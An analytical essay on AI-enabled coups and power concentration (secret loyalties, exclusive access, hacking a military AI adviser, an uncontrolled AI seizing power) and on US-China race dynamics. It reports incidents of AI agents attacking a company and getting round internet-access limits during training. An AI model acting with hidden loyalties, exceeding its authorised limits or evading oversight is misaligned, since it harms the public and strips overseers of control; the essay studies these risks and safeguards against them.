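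An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it is disposed to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Research suggests that developers can build such loyalties into AI systems and that the loyalties are hard to detect.

The third is exclusive access, where a few people control AI capabilities that no one else can use or check. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. A company head could demand an unrestricted and unmonitored version, citing productivity or legal risk, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. Many employees now need the best models for their research, but once AI does that research, the leaders might be the only people with access, and outsiders might not know how capable the newest systems are.

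### How large an AI workforce could be

By 2030, Davidson and colleagues estimate, an AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of an AI worker. They start from a forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the largest company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of their capacity, the total is roughly 10²³. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so if AI could do as much with each operation as a brain does, the number of copies would be between

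10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion.

The copies could work all day and night, almost five times the hours of an average American worker. That makes them equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people.

The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than a brain once it helps with its own development. The world has the equivalent of about 20 million full-time researchers in all fields, so the company's AI workforce would be a quarter of that size at the low end and 2,500 times as large at the high end. The calculation assumes that the company uses all its chips to run these workers, leaving none to train new models or serve customers, and that AI will match people by 2030, which is the most disputed part.

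### The routes to power

A company head who wanted to take over would need military force. If the army relied on AI that was secretly loyal to that person, it could be turned against the government. A company head with far better hacking tools than anyone else might take control of the army's robots and drones. The company could also build its own force. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its head orders the robots to make drones and attack. The researchers consider this scenario more plausible than a company building an army in secret from the start.

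A head of state already has authority over the armed forces and can openly demand that their AI obey. Such a leader could also take over without robots, by weakening elections, courts and the legislature from within, as leaders have done in Hungary and Venezuela. Governments have many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI would let a president enforce every minor law against political opponents and replace officials who might object. If the state relied on taxes from AI companies for its revenue, it would also depend less on its citizens' prosperity, as sometimes happens in oil-rich countries.

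Officers might have access to secret hacking tools that ministers and most soldiers lack. In one scenario, a few officers hack the AI adviser that the rest of the military uses so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Past plotters have used radio stations in much the same way, since people are less likely to resist a coup they think is over.

Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup may need very few troops. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 were enough in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A plotter might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army.

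These cases also show how much a coup depends on everyone else staying out. In Gabon, French troops put the president back in office within days. All three countries had been independent for less than 25 years, and coups are rare in mature democracies. Ten robots outside the White House would not be enough unless the plotters could also disable or mislead the rest of the American armed forces. That requires a much larger advantage in AI than one would guess from the number of troops in these coups.

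### How military competition makes a coup easier

Armies have good reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons, but an army that expects its rival to automate first may feel it can't wait. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to speed up weapons research so much that this pressure becomes intense. An official who asked for another year of testing, to make sure the robots would refuse an unlawful order, would have to justify the delay by pointing to a speculative danger at home when the danger from abroad was visible.

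Competition also encourages secrecy. Foreign spies are a real threat, so a government might limit knowledge of the best models to a handful of people. This would also exclude legislators, independent auditors and most of the developer's employees, the people most likely to notice someone misusing the models.

The most dangerous response, in their view, would be to merge all the leading developers into one national project. Nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its work, and the army would depend on it for everything. If the project gave the United States a two-year lead over China, its director would also be two years ahead of Congress, the courts and every other American company.

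Centralising AI development in a single project would end the race between American companies, free up money for safety, and make theft by foreign spies harder. Davidson and colleagues accept these advantages but advise against a single project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If one went ahead, they would want several companies to sell access to its models and several branches of government to oversee it. Their case for spreading control therefore conflicts with Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead and tight security, even if both are right about the dangers they describe.

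### What developers say about themselves

People who run AI companies have long worried about this. In 2017, when OpenAI was a non-profit with about 55 employees, its founders were negotiating over how to turn it into a business. Elon Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive. On 20 September his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, they said that the organisation's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

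Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman he didn't want to control the final AGI. A week earlier he had proposed a board that would grow to perhaps 16 members. He would have a quarter of the influence on it, but would "unequivocally have initial control". Sutskever and Brockman doubted he would give up that control. They also told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, and asked how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and the talks ended.

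The emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI chose which ones to include in its own account, and the people writing them were also bargaining over shares and jobs. Even so, the emails show that the founders took the danger seriously years before they had a product to sell, so their talk of dictatorship was very unlikely to be advertising.

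The emails also show a security dilemma between individuals. In 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. He and his colleagues feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an AGI dictatorship. Later, his colleagues feared that Musk could do the same. Musk left OpenAI, and in 2023 he started xAI, which added another competitor to the race.

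In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ranks the actors he worries might misuse AI to gain power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies like his own. The companies have the computers, the best models and the most expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could in principle "brainwash". But he notes that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what a takeover would require is illegal or would look very suspicious.

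Amodei called for close scrutiny of how AI companies are governed, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A month later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few companies had gained, almost by accident. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further, warning of "a surprise seizure of power by a range of dangerous actors" and arguing that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

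Amodei has little to gain from telling the public to distrust AI companies, which makes his warning more credible. His ranking deserves more caution because it puts his own industry last and fits his long-standing view that democracies must stay ahead of China. Davidson and colleagues don't rank the culprits this way, but they think company leaders are the most likely to put secret loyalties into AI systems.

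### What might stop a takeover

The most obvious obstacle to a company seizing power is its close competitors. The best American models are so evenly matched that rival companies could use theirs to help the government resist. Davidson and colleagues answer that this may change once AI does all the AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, within four months. If so, a company that automated its research four months before its rivals could end up as far ahead of them as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a model that struggled to write a coherent page. The 40% is Davidson's personal judgement about the speed of research. *AI-Enabled Coups* calls the risk of a coup "alarmingly high" but doesn't give a probability for it.

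Some of the evidence favours the sceptics. Between 2000 and 2020, only four groups trained models that were among the most expensive of their time, and more than twenty have done so since. The compute needed to match a given model falls by about two-thirds each year. At constant chip prices, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $110 million to match two years later. But the cost of training frontier models grows 2.5-fold each year, so the newest model would by then cost over $6 billion, which few organisations could pay. Competition between companies would also do little to restrain a president who could give orders to all of them.

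Employees could refuse to help, or warn the public. Musk made a similar argument in 2017, when he told his colleagues that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because they expected that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". Automation would weaken the employees' position further, because a company that no longer needs its researchers can ignore their threats to resign. However, the company can't reach that point without employees noticing, because some will lose their jobs or their access to the best models. They can say so while other institutions still have time to act. Employees are therefore a much better safeguard before AI research is automated than afterwards.

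The AI might refuse to help with a coup. Developers already train models to decline harmful requests, and a robot army that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect a constitution better than human soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues want AI trained in this way, but they see several problems. Companies keep versions of their models with few restrictions for their own research. An AI system usually has less information about current events than a person does, so a plotter could lie to it about what was happening. A plotter with a better AI adviser could also search for legal arguments that a human officer would reject but a military system might accept. Generals may not want weapons that decide for themselves which orders are lawful. And in a real constitutional crisis, with the president and the courts each claiming to be right, even a well-meaning system might not know whom to obey.

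If a developer couldn't control its AI, the system might help with the coup and then take power for itself. That risk ought to deter a cautious plotter, but not one who wrongly believed the system was obedient.

A developer also lacks physical force, and the government can send police to its offices and data centres. Private firms such as the East India Company have fielded armies before, but it took them decades and the permission of a state. Three of the four military routes that Davidson and colleagues describe work only if the state has already given AI control of enough weapons. The fourth needs factories, raw materials and time. They reply that governments are slow, since competition cases and new laws can take years, while AI might let an industry grow within months. That may be true of ordinary regulation, but a government that saw an armed threat could cut off the company's electricity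 the same day. Until it was strong enough to resist, the company would have to hide the threat or persuade the government not to act.

Whether anyone would notice in time depends on what outsiders are allowed to see. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no law required companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. Amodei reports that California, New York and Illinois have since passed transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. He now also wants compulsory outside testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. These tests would reveal a good deal about what a company's AI could do, but none of the four areas covers whether the AI serves the company's own leaders. A model that obeyed one person completely could still pass every test for misuse by strangers.

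### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules requiring their AI to follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security or create secret loyalties. They also want governments to adopt rules, such as requiring that military AI come from several independent suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Weapons research by powerful AI would need approval from more than one part of government.

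Rules like these are useless if the people in charge can quietly get round them. The paper therefore recommends that several people review changes to a model and that companies log how staff and executives use it. Outside auditors should have access to the training data and check the model for hidden aims. In one experiment the paper cites, the three teams with access to the training data found the aim researchers had hidden in a model, while a fourth team, which could only question the model, did not. The audits have to begin inside the developer, because checks that start when an army buys the system may come too late.

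Misuse is hard to detect even with good logs, because individual requests can look legitimate. Planning a lobbying campaign is legal, and people look for weaknesses in military software in order to fix them. A reviewer might need to see months of requests before recognising a plot.

They also want more people to have access to AI, though how many depends on the capability. AI that gives strategic advice should be available to almost everyone, including opposition parties. Hacking tools should go first to people who defend important systems. AI that designs weapons should stay restricted, but several public bodies should oversee it. Sharing dangerous tools gives spies and terrorists more chances to steal them, so it is probably safest if neither very few nor very many people have access.

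A leader could remove some of these safeguards with a single order. The table applies the reasoning of Davidson and colleagues to company heads and extends it to heads of state.

| Safeguard | Could a company head remove it alone? | Could a head of state? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own rules for its models | Yes | No, but could demand a version without them |
| Audits, logs and access controls inside the company | Yes, unless a law or contract requires them | No, but could claim exemptions for secret work |
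| Contract terms between company and government | No | No, but could switch to another supplier |
| Laws on testing and disclosure | No | No, but could stop enforcing them |
| Several suppliers for military AI | No | Perhaps, by centralising development |
| Oversight by the legislature and courts | No | Only if they give way |

Most of the public's current protections against company heads are in the first two rows. Contracts are stronger because both parties must agree to any change, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard a government may push. Laws are stronger still against a company, but they offer less protection from the president whose officials enforce them. The best protection against a head of state is probably an independent legislature with enough technical staff to understand what it is told.

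Davidson and colleagues think safeguards are worth having even if a leader can remove them. A leader who has to abolish an audit openly alerts the people around them, and some leaders would seize power only if the opportunity came without effort. Davidson and colleagues also hope people will agree to the rules early, while nobody knows who will end up with the most powerful AI. Agreement gets harder once one company or president can see that they will have it.

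## Does military rivalry really drive AI development?

Most of the arguments so far center on governments' fear of one another. If that fear is the main reason AI development moves so fast, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove most of the pressure. But if AI companies are mainly competing for customers and investors, they would keep racing even if the two governments stopped.

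Security and commercial motives for developing AI are hard to tell apart. A model that writes software for a bank can also write it for an army, and companies that want favours from a government have good reason to talk about national security. Public statements are therefore weak evidence by themselves. Spending is better evidence, and so are decisions in which security and profit favour different choices.

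### The official case for being first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The US government has instead left frontier models to private companies and tried to make their work easier. The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years*, a FedScoop article by the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group, praises the plan for removing regulations and speeding up data centres and energy projects. Companies would have wanted these changes even if China had no AI industry, though they might have found them harder to get.

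The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was more direct about military competition. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that they should weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far an AI system does what people intend. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. Seven flagship projects, including one meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", had six months to give their first demonstrations.

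This is strong evidence that rivalry speeds up the military's use of AI, but much weaker evidence that it speeds up the building of frontier models, because the Pentagon appears to be following the companies. Hegseth described the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation and planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment in AI. He wanted the latest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, a target that fits an organisation adopting the technology better than one driving its development. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also stressed that the department has historically used too little AI.

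In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate and named China as the most capable competitor (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). But apart from a passage on hacking, her long statement had only two short paragraphs on AI, after drug cartels, missiles and the Arctic. She did not mention AGI or suggest that China was trying to build superintelligence. One of her worries was that machines might act against American interests on their own.

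By October the language was stronger. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead in AI, which he calls "super intelligence", and put Jay Clayton, who now has Gabbard's old job, in charge of it. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that coming second would increase the risks from adversaries and that being first would make them easier to deal with. This is a shorter version of Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead, and it also assumes the leader would use its lead for safety.

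The force looks less like a military body than its name and chairman suggest. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Michael, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials said the force would leave industry mainly responsible for managing AI's risks, as Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reported.

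Clayton said the United States also had to stay ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. None of those three countries has a company close to the frontier, so they are a poor reason to build the next model sooner, though they are a good reason to guard models against theft and misuse.

### What security officials told OpenAI

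OpenAI consulted 18 people for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026). They included former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, two former deputy national security advisers, several leaders of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and OpenAI's own chief economist.

Some of them did talk about a race. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, said the most important thing was "to get there first". But the prizes he described, fusion power and a $500 electric car, were largely commercial. He thought they could let a country "own the economy of the world".

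Others were more concerned that the armed forces couldn't absorb the technology they already had. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared them to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. Another expert thought officials had enough information about AI but didn't yet believe it in their gut. If fear of China had been the main force behind AI development, these officials would probably have been convinced much earlier.

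The paper serves OpenAI's interests in some respects. OpenAI chose whom to ask and which remarks to print, and it sells AI to governments. Pruet and colleagues suggest that states track their "National Inference Compute", roughly how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce. A government that adopted this measure would consider itself stronger when it had more of what OpenAI sells. Pruet and colleagues also want governments to rely on AI companies for better technical information.

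The rest of the paper includes points that a company trying to start a crash programme would probably have left out. Pruet and colleagues say a country could weaken itself by investing too heavily in the wrong kind of AI, and that nobody they interviewed claimed to know the best course of action. They also warn that if AI improved abruptly, a country that was behind might have reason to attack.

### Who pays, and who buys

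Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about five times the Pentagon's whole 2025 budget for research, development and testing, which Pruet and colleagues put at about $140 billion. Most of the Pentagon's budget goes on things other than AI. The Pentagon's spending on AI alone is hard to total, because much of it is part of larger weapons programmes and some is secret.

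The comparison is rough, since capital spending mostly buys buildings and equipment, and some of Amazon's goes on warehouses, but the gap is too large for that to change the answer. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, and the four companies planned to spend more than 20 times as much in a single year. The commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project was asking the state to join a private effort already much bigger than the original.

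The US government used to be a more important funder of advanced technology. In 2016 the United States spent about $78 billion on defence research, more than seven times as much as all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country in the world.

The companies also have plenty of customers. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single unnamed source in a Reuters report. These figures extrapolate from recent sales and may not hold for a full year. They are also much smaller than the $725 billion, although that sum covers much more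 than the two companies' models. Investors are clearly counting on further growth, which is far more likely to come from business customers than from militaries.

Chinese companies also sell mainly to businesses and consumers. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes a crowded market where each company makes money in its own way.

| Company | What it offers | How it hopes to gain |
|---|---|---|
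| ByteDance | Doubao, a chatbot with over 100 million daily users | A larger share of China's consumer market |
| Alibaba | Qwen models, free to download | Customers for its cloud computing |
| Zhipu | Help for businesses installing AI, over 60% of its revenue | Fees from those businesses |
| MiniMax | Online access to its models | Sales abroad, about 70% of its revenue |
| DeepSeek | Models that are free to download | A reputation that attracts researchers |

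The table leaves out government customers, and a Chinese company that sells to businesses may also sell to the army. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. Even so, a company that earns most of its money abroad, or gives its models away to win cloud customers, is behaving as a company with no military mission would.

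Spending figures show who pays for AI, but not how fast companies would have developed it without government help. Some of the most valuable help costs a government almost nothing, such as approving a power line quickly, keeping a foreign competitor from buying chips, or declining to pass a safety law. If Washington does these things because it fears China, that fear could speed up AI development considerably without showing up in any budget.

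### What China is trying to do

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders do not talk publicly as if they were trying to get there first. They cite "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI. He goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

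His conclusion is about who makes this claim about China, and the claim could be true even if only Americans made it. The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence of whether it is true. If Beijing expected the best model to decide the balance of power, it would be strange to let its companies publish their best models for American companies to download and study.

There is some evidence on the other side. China has had a national plan since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, as FedScoop reports, but the plan predates large language models, and a country can lead the world in AI without building superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Americans had begun to notice such talk. However, Wu has shareholders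 to impress, as American chief executives do. The party journal *Qiushi* has since discussed an intelligence explosion, so the idea has reached people close to the leadership. But the discussion was a warning about loss of control, which is at least as good a reason for caution as for speed.

Gabbard told the Senate that China was rapidly modernising its forces and wanted to be able to seize Taiwan, although it probably preferred to unify with the island peacefully. The FedScoop article adds that Beijing has hidden malware in American infrastructure and makes its technology companies report flaws in foreign software to the state. These are reasons to expect China to want AI for drones and hacking, but they don't show that it is seeking a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence, which the case for an American crash programme assumes.

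The hardest problem is that China's choices may reflect what it can do rather than what it wants. American companies have far more compute. A Chinese government that wanted to race but couldn't get enough chips might do what Beijing does now, encouraging cheap models and wide use while its chip industry catches up. If so, China would start racing as soon as it had the hardware. Its spending at that point would be much better evidence of its intentions than its speeches are today.

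The US government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed the next few months would decide who dominated the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips. In November 2026 it moved to tighten access to chips again, so its policy may reflect a changing balance between chip sales and security as much as a settled view of China.

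### Who benefits from talking about a race

Companies use the race to argue for different things. In an August 2026 essay quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The American Edge Project used the prospect of Chinese superintelligence to argue for deregulation. According to Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), Jack Clark of Anthropic said before testifying to Congress in June 2025 that China was well placed to power large data centres and that America should build most of its own at home. But he also said that winning the race would not be enough without solving AI's safety problems.

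Rendall and colleagues think some of these people sincerely believe what they say, while others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in tougher policies exaggerated foreign dangers, as the US Air Force did in its estimates of Soviet missiles.

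A commercial interest, such as Aschenbrenner's investment fund, doesn't make a warning false. But the companies know much more than officials do about how capable their models are and how close their Chinese competitors have come. A government that relies on them for this information will find it hard to tell a real threat from a sales pitch. The problem may be getting worse. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, still advises Trump on AI, according to Khaleej Times, and the government has to decide whether to allow sales of Nvidia's chips to China.

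### August to November 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 came close to testing the two explanations. If security pressure kept companies developing AI, one would expect them to find it very hard to stop, and Washington to push them to resume. If commercial pressure were stronger, they might stop briefly to fix a dangerous product, but they would want any longer slowdown to apply to their competitors too.

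OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, one of OpenAI's agents got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

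Company heads also asked for a slower pace across the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Neither promised to slow down alone. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety, ETV Bharat reported. Other companies would therefore have had to slow down without Meta.

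Amodei and Altman were therefore willing to let in outside evaluators whatever their competitors did, but wanted others to join them before slowing down. Hosting evaluators need not delay a laboratory's releases, while slowing down alone may put it behind its competitors. Competitors also can't safely agree among themselves to delay their products, because doing so could break antitrust law. They need the government to set a common pace, or at least to allow them to agree on one.

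The administration refused. Trump argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, according to Khaleej Times. On 30 September, Clayton told CNBC that backing away while other countries developed the technology would not be a sound strategy, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported. The day before, the companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

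Fear of China may not be the real reason for the refusal. Clayton also argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harms from AI, an argument that doesn't depend on China. The administration opposed tighter regulation of AI in any case. On 29 September Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Yet a joint slowdown is the obvious answer to the worry that China would gain from an American one. By late November the two had discussed AI in Shenzhen, but Bessent said the competition would go on as before.

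The four main American companies also kept releasing new models. Amar Ujala counted 12 in the six weeks to 18 November, including some from the two companies whose heads had asked for a slower pace. The pauses may have delayed particular models, but they did not visibly slow the industry.

The companies' own incentives seem to govern each company's pace from month to month. OpenAI could stop work on its most capable models without Washington's permission, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to start again. The government's incentives matter most when companies want a rule that binds all of them. Competition with China gives officials a reason to refuse such a rule, whether or not it is their main reason. An agreement with Beijing would remove that reason, but the companies would still compete for the same customers unless Washington then slowed them all down.

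## How long a lead lasts and how fast it becomes military strength

Better AI gives a state power over its rivals only if the state's lead lasts long enough for its armed forces to use it. On most measures the American lead over China in 2026 was four to eight months, while armed forces usually take years to absorb a new technology. Sceptics conclude that the lead will disappear before it matters much. The strongest replies are that AI progress could become far faster, and that hacking doesn't depend on factories.

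### Inventing a technology and using it well

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz asks why some states adopt a military innovation and others don't. He looks at how much the innovation costs and how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and ideas about how to fight. Making those changes is often harder than finding the money. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies were quicker to make them the main striking force of a fleet.

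Under Horowitz's theory, a state that manages the painful reorganisation an innovation requires may stay ahead for a long time, because rivals can buy the equipment much more easily than they can copy the reorganisation. An American lead that came from how its forces worked could therefore last longer than a lead in models alone, which would be easier to match.

Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Technologies such as electricity and computers are useful in almost every industry, but they take decades to spread. He finds that the largest gains went to the country that spread them most widely, often not the one with the most celebrated inventions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools through its industries, partly because it trained many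 ordinary mechanical engineers. *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the same reasoning to competition with China and argues that the United States won't win just because its models get higher test scores.

In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 talk, the military analyst Scharre also expects the winner to be whoever finds the best ways of using AI. In an earlier article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that there was no arms race in the usual sense, in which military spending rises unusually fast as each side responds to the other, as it did when Britain and Germany built battleships before 1914. Military AI was still a small part of defence budgets, and Scharre thought it was more like the computer than a battleship. But he worried that competing states would rush unsafe systems into service.

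These arguments are persuasive about which state will be stronger in 20 or 30 years, but they are less useful for judging whether a state could do something decisive during a short lead. The historical cases also involve technologies that people had to install factory by factory and ship by ship. AI might eventually do some of that work itself, for example by rewriting the old software it has to run alongside.

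### The gap in 2026

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, run their own tests. The table shows results from Epoch AI, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model (2026).

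| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, general ability, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and the best closed models, hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

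A developer's lead is roughly the time a rival takes to match one of its models. For example, AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from February, a gap of about four months on those tasks.

A gap in months doesn't tell us how different two models are. CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

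1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. At the current pace, eight months makes a large difference to what a model can do.

The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported itself, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind, though its technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI included tests that developers can't see in advance. On one, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. On a well-known public test of scientific knowledge, the scores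 were 96% and 90%. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, similarly suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A widely quoted figure from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). It compares ratings from a website where people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) lists the best American model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one at 1,464. These ratings work like chess ratings, so a difference of 39 points means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The gap may be that small on everyday questions, which both models can answer well, but the ratings are of little use for judging the models' military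 value.

The best single estimate of the gap between the most capable American and Chinese models, open or closed, is probably six to eight months. 80,000 Hours estimates six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Counting China's closed models doesn't change the estimate much. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. None of these estimates covers unreleased models from either country.

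Leads between individual models are much shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. First place has since changed hands 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

### How a lead leaks away

Copying from model outputs may be the most important way a lead leaks to rivals. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a rival's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies forbid this, but it doesn't require breaking into their systems. Heffernan relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the American advantage in compute would be worth about 13 months without distillation, and that Chinese companies recover roughly half of that by copying. The estimate depends on a debatable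 conversion from compute into months. If it is roughly right, stopping the copying would lengthen the lead more than several months of faster American research would.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of Washington's limits on chips and its crackdown on distillation. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on policy, though Chinese developers may find ways around the new limits, as they have before.

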